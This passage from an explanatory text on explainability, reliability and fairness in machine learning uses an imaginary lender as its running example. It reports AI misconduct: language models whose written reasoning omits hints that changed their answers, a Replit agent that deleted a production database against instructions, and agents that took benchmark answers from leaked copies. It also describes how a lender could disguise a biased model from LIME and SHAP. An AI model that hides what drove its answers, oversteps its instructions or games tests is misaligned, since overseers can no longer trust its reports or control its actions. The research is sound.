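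Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five methods this way on text and tabular data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases, including LIME on tabular data. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped. So a lender can't use people's ratings of its explanations to judge whether the explanations inform them.

### Different methods, different explanations

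Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees cared most about which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against. The researchers turned these concerns into measures. The simplest is feature agreement:

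$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{\text{number of features in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

If one method ranks income, debt and years in job as the top three features, and another ranks debt, income and age, their feature agreement is 2/3. Their rank agreement is zero because it also requires shared features to be in the same position.

The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on only seven features about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a model that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they explained large patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods explaining single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

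Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, practitioners reported either resolving such conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve them. When they had to choose, they often chose SHAP.

Disagreement alone doesn't show that either method is wrong. LIME estimates how the score changes near the applicant, while Shapley values divide the difference between her score and the average among the features, so debt can rank high under one method and low under the other. Both methods label their results "importance", and few readers will know which of these quantities they are looking at. A lender that understands the difference can run several methods and show the applicant the result most flattering to the lender.

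### Innocent explanations for discriminating models

A dishonest lender can go further and build the model to deceive the explanation method. Many of the made-up cases on which LIME and SHAP query a model look unlike any real person. Slack and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell real cases from made-up ones, and used it to switch between two models:

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

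Here f discriminates and ψ uses only a harmless decoy feature. Real people get f's decisions, while the explanation method mostly receives ψ's outputs. For the defendant above, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and its coefficient for the decoy was 0.42.

They tried this on the defendant data, on crime rates in US communities, and on German credit applications. In each case, f used only race or gender. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack moved that feature out of first place.

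| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

SHAP held up better partly because its values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread credit over several features. The attack on SHAP also changed some of the model's decisions. The model disguised against SHAP matched f on only 75% to 91% of test cases, depending on the dataset, while the one disguised against LIME matched f on all of them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

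The attack assumes a regulator who can query the model but can't see its code, and who relies on explanations to detect bias. The disguised model still sorts real defendants largely by race, and anyone with a record of its decisions and each defendant's race could discover this by comparing the decisions across races.

"Fairwashing" achieves a similar result without changing the model. Aïvodji and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2019, searched simple imitations of an unfair black box for one that matched it closely and appeared fair. The owner can then present that imitation as the explanation. Fairwashing exploits the same variety of near-equal models that Rudin calls the Rashomon set.

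### What feature attributions cannot establish

Even an honest developer using a correct implementation faces a mathematical limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) concerns methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average or baseline output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions.

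The theorems concern what someone can infer from such attributions about how the model would respond to a change. Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone, the average score is 50, and one applicant scores 70. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be +20. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would raise her score. It would if the model's score rises steadily with income, but not if the score peaks just below her income and then declines, with the rest of the curve arranged to keep the average at 50. The attribution is +20 in both models, so any rule that answers her question from that number alone must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one of them.

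Bilodeau and colleagues prove a similar result for models with many features. No matter how someone interprets the attributions, there are models for which the interpretation does no better than random guessing at questions such as whether the model is sensitive to a feature or whether a change would help an applicant.

The proof needs a class of models flexible enough to contain both kinds of curve, and neural networks easily qualify. It also assumes that the reader has only the attributions. A lender that knows its model is linear can calculate the slope exactly from the attribution for income and the applicant's distance from the average income. The theorems cover the worst case, so they don't establish the share of real models for which an attribution misleads.

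Someone who can query the model can still use a much simpler method, which is to raise the applicant's income by 1,000 dollars and see how the score changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a concrete question like this, because repeated queries can answer it better than a general-purpose attribution can.

### Do language models report what drove their answers?

Researchers usually test a language model's written reasoning by planting a known cause here too. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In an early version of this test, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the example questions so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often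 picked the option in that position, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports the best-known results for models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference.

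Young also scored the same reasoning in two ways. The first method used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. The second counted any matching keyword as an acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
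| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor's opinion, the result ranges from about half to nearly all, depending on the judge. A model can mention the professor and then write as if it had worked out the answer alone, which satisfies a keyword search but not the stricter judge. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the scoring rule.

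Many users see only a model's final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed that answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning contained keywords from the hint but the final answer did not. Both contained them in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. A bank that logged the reasoning but sent customers only the answer would often withhold the more informative text.

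Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence also depends on where the influence comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and then a question on which those preferences might sway the answer. They checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue. All 15 models stated it less often when the cue arrived through a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message, a gap of 8 to 77 percentage points. All of them also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.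 This is a problem for systems that gather their own information, since much of what influences them arrives through tools.

Planted hints are artificial, but models also give unfaithful explanations on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Conmy and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. This test detects only unfaithfulness that produces a contradiction, so these much lower figures are consistent with the hint studies.

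Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting a hint may make the reasoning incomplete without making it false. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning unfaithful. When they replaced some of that reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in over 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so the replaced text had influenced those answers. They also sampled repeatedly and found that, with a professor's hint, the chance of at least one of 16 attempts mentioning it was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts hardly raised that chance when hints were hidden in metadata or marked by black squares.

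The objection limits what the hint studies prove. A 25% acknowledgement rate does not mean that 75% of the reasoning was invented. But people who rely on the reasoning usually read one attempt, and if it omits the factor that changed the answer, it is inadequate for them whether it is called "incomplete" or "unfaithful". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they still recommend reading the reasoning for communication and monitoring. They criticise people for relying on it without checking. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods, 21.7% had central claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful, as did 14 of the 35 medical papers.

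Developers' own assessments can be more favourable. In 2026, Anthropic judged that the written reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 was "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". Such reasoning is useful for predicting what a model will do next, but it may still omit influences that someone contesting a decision would want to know about.

### Finding bugs with imperfect explanations

An explanation can show a developer where to look even if it is incomplete or not very accurate. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that was good at recognising horses in a standard collection of photographs. Heatmaps of its decisions highlighted a corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they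 pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Accuracy tests had missed the fault because the test photographs had the same tags.

The heatmap only raised a suspicion, and editing the pictures provided the evidence, so the discovery would stand even if the heatmap method had failed every test above. Afroogh and colleagues, despite their scepticism, grant that the tools are useful for debugging. But an explanation that reveals nothing suspicious doesn't show that the model is sound, as the disguised classifiers demonstrate.

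An explanation that helps a developer may also do little for an applicant. Suppose that, according to LIME, asking for a larger loan would improve her chances of approval. That looks like a mistake, and Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, agree that a conflict with sound intuition reveals an error. But it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among applicants like her. That gives a developer a place to start searching, but it doesn't prove that the lender was wrong about her.

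## How reliability is defined, built in and measured

Reliability concerns a model's predictions, which can often be wrong even when an explanation describes the model exactly. Testers measure how accurate the model is on new cases, whether its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, how well it performs when inputs change or are designed to cause errors, and how consistently it behaves over repeated runs and over time. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

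### Accuracy on new cases

A flexible model can memorise its training data, so developers hold some cases back and test the finished model on them. If the imaginary lender's 1,000 applicants were such a test set, the model would be correct for 844 of them. With 1,000 test cases, a result of 84.4% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 82% to 87%.

Accuracy also depends on how common the outcome is. Since 720 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, a rule that approved everyone would be right 72% of the time. A hospital model that never predicted a condition affecting 3% of patients would be 97% accurate but miss every case. Testers therefore often also report the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the cases. A model that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 0.5, however rare the condition.

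The held-back cases usually come from the same branches and years as the training cases. A good result on them shows that the model works for similar applicants, but not how well it would work in another region or after a recession.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that 80% of the applicants it scores at 0.8 repay. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts N cases into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of people who actually repaid, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases n:

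$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share who repaid in bin } b - \text{average score in bin } b\,\big|$$

Suppose the lender's model scores 100 applicants at 0.8, of whom 70 repay, and another 100 at 0.6, of whom 60 repay. The model overestimates the repayment rate by 0.10 in the first bin and matches it in the second, so the calibration error is ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0 = 0.05.

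The bins are convenient, but they can hide errors. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) defines the exact error using the repayment rate at each individual score, and notes that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. For example, a bin might contain 50 applicants scored at 0.72, of whom 41 repay, and 50 scored at 0.78, of whom 34 repay. The average score is 0.75 and 75 of the 100 repay, so the bin shows no error, even though the model is off by 0.10 for both groups and ranks them in the wrong order. If most scores are close to 1, bins of equal width also put nearly everyone in the top bin, so some researchers use bins with equal numbers of cases instead.

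A model can be well calibrated and still not be useful. A model that gave all 1,000 applicants a score of 0.72 would be perfectly calibrated, because 72% of them would repay, but the lender couldn't use the scores to decide whom to approve. The lender also needs the model to give higher scores to people who repay than to people who don't. Statisticians call this discrimination, and AUC measures it.

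Developers can often repair calibration without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a single number T. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) describes fitting T on a validation set (data kept out of training) by choosing the value that makes the recorded outcomes most probable. For the 200 applicants above, that T is about 1.55. It turns 0.8 into 0.71 and 0.6 into 0.57, and the calibration error falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. Some error remains because any T that lowers the high scores also lowers the 0.6s, which were already right.

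More flexible methods would fit this example exactly. Platt scaling also shifts all the log-odds by a constant, and isotonic calibration fits any curve that never decreases. With few validation cases, though, a flexible curve may fit noise in the data.

Temperature scaling never changes which outcome has the highest predicted probability. It can still change lending decisions, because few lenders would approve every applicant whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5. A lender with a threshold of 0.75 would approve applicants scored at 0.8, but refuse them if recalibration lowered their scores below 0.75.

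### Letting the model abstain

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argues that a model should in effect answer "I don't know" when it can't handle a request, and that most models in practical use can't do this. The paper treats the problem as one of getting models to estimate their own confidence. Once a model has a usable confidence score, the deployer can let it handle cases above a set minimum and send the rest to a person.

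If the lender approves all 200 applicants in the calibration example, 130 of them, or 65%, repay. If it lets the model approve only those scored at 0.8, 70% repay, but the model handles only half the cases. Testers show this trade-off as a curve, plotting the model's accuracy against the share of cases it handles. If the model's confidence carries information, accuracy rises as the model handles fewer cases. Otherwise, the curve stays flat.

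Abstention therefore depends more on discrimination than on calibration. The model that scores everyone at 0.72 can't be used to pick out doubtful cases for the loan officer. When abstention works, she receives the harder half of the applicants, so overall accuracy depends on how well she decides those cases.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives the lender a guarantee about its uncertainty without assuming that the model is any good. In place of a single prediction, it produces a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This probability is called coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most widely used version. With 99 past borrowers who were not in the training data, it goes like this:

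1. Choose an error score that is large when the model is badly wrong. A simple one is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened.
2. Calculate the error score for each of the 99 borrowers and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, rounding up if necessary. The answer is 90, so the 90th smallest score is the cut-off.
4. For a new applicant, keep every outcome whose error score would be no larger than the cut-off.

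Suppose the cut-off is 0.65, so the method keeps any outcome with a probability of at least 0.35. For the applicant whose probability of repayment is 0.74, it keeps "repay" and drops "default", which has a probability of 0.26. An applicant with a repayment probability of 0.60 gets both outcomes, which is a form of abstention. An applicant at 0.30 gets only "default".

This works because, if nothing sets the new applicant apart from the 99 past borrowers, her error score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to theirs, even though nobody can calculate it yet. It falls at or below the cut-off if it is among the lowest 90, which has a 90% chance. *Multi Split Conformal Prediction* (2021) proves that the coverage is exact when there are no ties and the permitted error rate is a multiple of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past cases. A 10% error rate meets that condition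 with 99 cases, but with 100, rounding would push the coverage slightly above 90%.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a less accurate model produces larger prediction sets. If most applicants received the set "repay or default", the guarantee would still be valid but of little use to the lender. The guarantee is also an average over the possible calibration samples. With only 99 cases, a lender could easily end up, by chance, with a cut-off that covers 87% of future applicants.

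The argument requires exchangeability, which means that changing the order of the past borrowers and the new applicant would not change the joint probability of their data. Independent draws from one unchanging population satisfy this, but real lending often doesn't, because the lender's calibration cases are all people it approved, and an ordinary applicant is not a random draw from that group. The guarantee then covers only people like those the lender approved in the past.

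### Coverage for groups

Even when exchangeability holds, 90% overall coverage allows large differences between groups. Suppose the lender's sets contain the true outcome for 564 of the 600 applicants in group A (94%) and 336 of the 400 in group B (84%). Overall coverage is 900 of 1,000, which meets the target of 90%, but the sets miss the true outcome more than twice as often for group B as for group A.

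A common cause of this pattern is the simple error score above, which Angelopoulos and Bates note tends to give too little coverage to hard groups and too much to easy ones. A single cut-off treats an error of 0.65 the same in every group, so if group B's repayment is harder to predict, more of its members' errors exceed the cut-off.

The direct remedy is to calibrate each group separately, with its own sorted list of scores and cut-off. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) describes this as attainable for groups the deployer chooses in advance, and reports that researchers have proved it impossible to guarantee coverage for every individual without further assumptions. Small groups are a practical difficulty. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) gives a form of the method that adds an infinite score to the list, which becomes the cut-off when there are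 too few calibration cases. At 90% coverage, a group with eight calibration cases gets an infinite cut-off, so its prediction sets contain every possible outcome.

People also belong to several groups at once, so *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends conformal prediction to overlapping groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) tested such methods on predictions of how Alzheimer's disease would develop and found that one conformal procedure gave too little coverage to 44% of the high-risk subgroups. A method designed for overlapping groups restored the coverage, but its prediction bands for rare clinical subgroups were 1.68 times as wide as the baseline's. The bands from the paper's own method were up to about 35% narrower. Some extra width is unavoidable if outcomes for patients in those subgroups are harder to predict.

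### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. The kind of shift determines what the lender can do about it.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes but the relation between facts and outcomes stays the same. For example, the lender might start advertising to self-employed people, who were rare in its training data. If it knows how much more common they have become, it can give past self-employed borrowers extra weight when it recalibrates or computes a conformal cut-off. This helps only if it has records of some self-employed borrowers.

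In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common. The two groups in the lender's table show the effect of such a difference. The model has the same approval rates in both groups for people who would repay and for people who would not, but the repayment rate is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. As a result, 92% of the approved loans in group A are good (432 of 468), compared with 82% in group B (216 of 264). If a recession lowered group A's repayment rate to 60%, its share of good loans would also fall to 82%, even if both approval rates stayed fixed.

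Concept shift changes the relation between the inputs and the outcome. For example, ten years with one employer may predict repayment well until the employer's industry starts laying people off. Reweighting old borrowers cannot fix this, because their outcomes no longer reflect what happens to such people, so the lender needs new labels.

A model's uncertainty estimates only sometimes reveal that an input differs from the training data. In one example from Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes, a model trained on one stretch of a wave makes wrong predictions outside that stretch, but its estimated uncertainty also grows there. In another, a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on pictures of clothing and assigned very low uncertainty to some of them. A confident prediction is therefore weak evidence that an input resembles the training data.

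### Hostile inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change a model's output, such as a photograph with a faint pattern added or a loan form with the income rounded in the applicant's favor. The alteration can be tiny because the attacker can search for the changes to which the model is most sensitive.

Adversarial training exposes the model to such attacks while it learns. For each training case x with label y, the algorithm first searches for the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that most increases the model's error L. It then adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the error on that altered case:

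$$\min_{\theta}\; \text{average over cases of}\; \Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Madry and colleagues published the standard form of adversarial training in 2018. On a collection of small photographs, their ordinary network was right about 95% of the time on unaltered images but only about 4% of the time under attack. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to about 46% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images to about 87%, so the network still failed on more than half of the attacked images. The 46% applies only to the attack they used, and a better attack could lower it.

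Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the output. For a simple model, the proof can be arithmetic. At a threshold of 0.7, an applicant needs log-odds of 0.85, and the applicant in the earlier additive model has 1.05. If an error of up to 2,000 in her stated income could lower the terms that involve income by at most 0.15 in total, her log-odds would be at least 0.90 and she would still get the loan.

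Large neural networks are too complicated for that calculation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed an alternative called randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. If a share p of noisy copies gets the same one of two answers, that answer is safe against every change shorter than

$$\sigma \times \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

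Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of the normal distribution. When p is 90%, the safe distance is 1.28σ. More noise extends the distance but makes the images harder to classify. Since the software estimates p from a sample, the certificate holds with a chosen high probability.

A robustness certificate covers only input changes within its stated limit, so one that covers small changes in an applicant's income gives little assurance about how a lending model will perform in a recession. It also guarantees only that the model's decisions are stable. A model that approved every applicant would be perfectly certified, even though it would approve people who could not repay.

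### The Epic sepsis model

Testing on outside data means running a finished model on cases from other places or later periods, preferably with testers who did not build it. The Epic Sepsis Model shows how much such testing can reveal. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with record-keeping software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model recalculates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

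Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. A team at the University of Michigan then tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold they examined, it raised alerts for 18% of the hospitalisations but still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. A patient flagged by the model had a 12% chance of having sepsis.

The labels explain much of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, said that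 Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the useful one. In dependability engineers' terms, the model followed a poor specification of the task.

Later studies confirmed the weak performance and found that it varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65, but results differed between sites far more than chance would explain. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

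Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores the model produced in live operation. To compare the sites, the study used each site's threshold for catching 60% of sepsis cases.

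| Health system | Threshold (0–100) | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version did better at every one. But a Michigan hospital that used Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and perhaps far fewer. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the study had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

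The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The results in the table come from judging the model once per visit. When Wong and colleagues judged every 15-minute score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.85, and staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the first, four years after the Michigan results were published.

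### Monitoring after release

Validation measures a model's performance at one time, so a deployer has to keep checking it. The deployer can compare new applicants' data with the training data as soon as applications arrive, and can monitor the scores for drift. Neither check is conclusive, because predictions can stay accurate when the mix of applicants changes and can fail after a concept shift that leaves the mix unchanged.

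The deployer needs to know actual outcomes to measure accuracy and calibration directly. A lender may wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could estimate this by approving a small random sample of applicants who score below the threshold, at the cost of some bad loans.

A deployed model can also alter the outcomes used to judge it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt staff to order both, which could make the model appear more accurate. The researchers checked for this by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version went live, and found no significant difference. They also note that the hospitals were already using alerts from the first version, so behaviour probably changed less than it would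 have with an entirely new system.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as searching the web, querying a database or issuing a refund. Its failures can do more damage than a wrong score from a loan model. For example, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. Unlike an ordinary loan model, an agent also behaves differently from one attempt to the next.

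In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability separately from average success, using four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors.

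Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed the data format. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They used another language model to check for rule violations, such as charging the wrong amount, and grade their severity.

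If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2p-1)^2$$

The formula gives a score of 1 to an agent that always succeeds and to one that always fails. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. An airline agent that approved the same refund request three times in five would score close to zero, and two customers with identical claims could get different answers. The first version of the formula mistakenly gave zero for anything short of perfect agreement, an error that outside readers noticed.

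Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between stated confidence and the result. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores of all 15 agents on the twelve measures, and higher is always better:

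| Measure | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Similar cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score (reversed) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Tool failures | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Changed data formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
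| Tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Mildness of violations | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The agents' accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability scores ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought small improvements in reliability. The two ranges are not closely comparable, because the overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most agents were already near the maximum for robustness. Predictability alone nearly doubled from the weakest agent to the strongest.

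The evidence on consistency is more convincing. An agent that was right 27.6% of the time had an overall consistency of 0.76, while one that was right 71.1% of the time had 0.72. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for repeating its outcomes, higher than most of the others, presumably because it kept failing the same tasks. Consistency also varies with the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

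Agents are also weak at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to their correct answers than to their wrong ones. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, where chance is 0.5, so its confidence is almost no help in choosing which answers to check. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance for choosing which cases to hand over. Newer models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but not reliably better at identifying their failures.

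Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Their safety measure multiplies the chance of a violation by its expected severity, but even then an agent that deletes a database once in 100 runs can get an excellent score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task. A test of only the final result would count an agent as successful if it skipped an identity check but booked the right flight.

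The tests themselves had reliability problems. The researchers found that agents could get some of GAIA's answers from a stray file or from online copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to both. The faulty τ-bench tasks had also made agents look overconfident, because an agent that solved a task and said so lost marks when the answer key was wrong. The newest model tested came out in May 2026, so the figures don't cover later models.

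Improving a model's accuracy guarantees consistency only at 100%, when the model never fails. Below that, two agents with the same accuracy can differ a great deal in how predictably they fail. If an airline's agent always fails on the same kind of refund, the airline can send those requests to a person, but if the failures change from day to day, it has to check everything or accept the errors. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the standard should rise with autonomy. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant for someone who reviews its work, but it isn't fit to act alone.

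## What it means for a model to treat groups fairly

A model can be accurate overall and still treat one group worse than another. The imaginary lender's model is fair under one common definition of fair treatment and unfair under two others.

### Definitions that compare groups

In the formulas below, D = 1 means the lender approves an applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. The vertical bar means "among", so the left side of the next formula is the approval rate among members of group A.

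Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

A lender that approves 78% of applicants from group A and 66% from group B fails statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates. The measure rests on the moral claim that groups should share an opportunity equally, regardless of their records. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. It is also practical, because checking it doesn't require knowing who would have repaid. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, notes that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it.

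US employment regulators use a looser version called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact (*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). The lender's ratio is 66/78, or 85%, so the lender would pass if the rule covered loans. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who would repay, 80% of group A and 60% of group B, and would fail with a ratio of 75%.

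Demographic parity also doesn't depend on which members of a group get the loans. The lender could raise group B's approval rate to 78% by approving 48 randomly chosen applicants it now refuses, about 40 of whom would default.

Equalised odds compares people with the same outcome. Those who would repay must have the same chance of approval in each group, and so must those who would not:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

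The lender passes the test because its rates are 90% and 30% in both groups. The test rests on the moral claim that people who would behave the same way deserve the same treatment. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) presents two advantages of this definition, which are that a perfect model always passes and that a model that works well only for the majority fails.

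Predictive parity compares people who received the same decision. Equal shares of the approved applicants must repay:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=B)$$

Under this criterion, an approval should indicate the same chance of repayment in every group. The lender fails because 92.3% of approved applicants in group A repay, compared with 81.8% in group B. A loan officer who knows these figures has a reason to be more suspicious of approved applicants from group B, including those who would repay.

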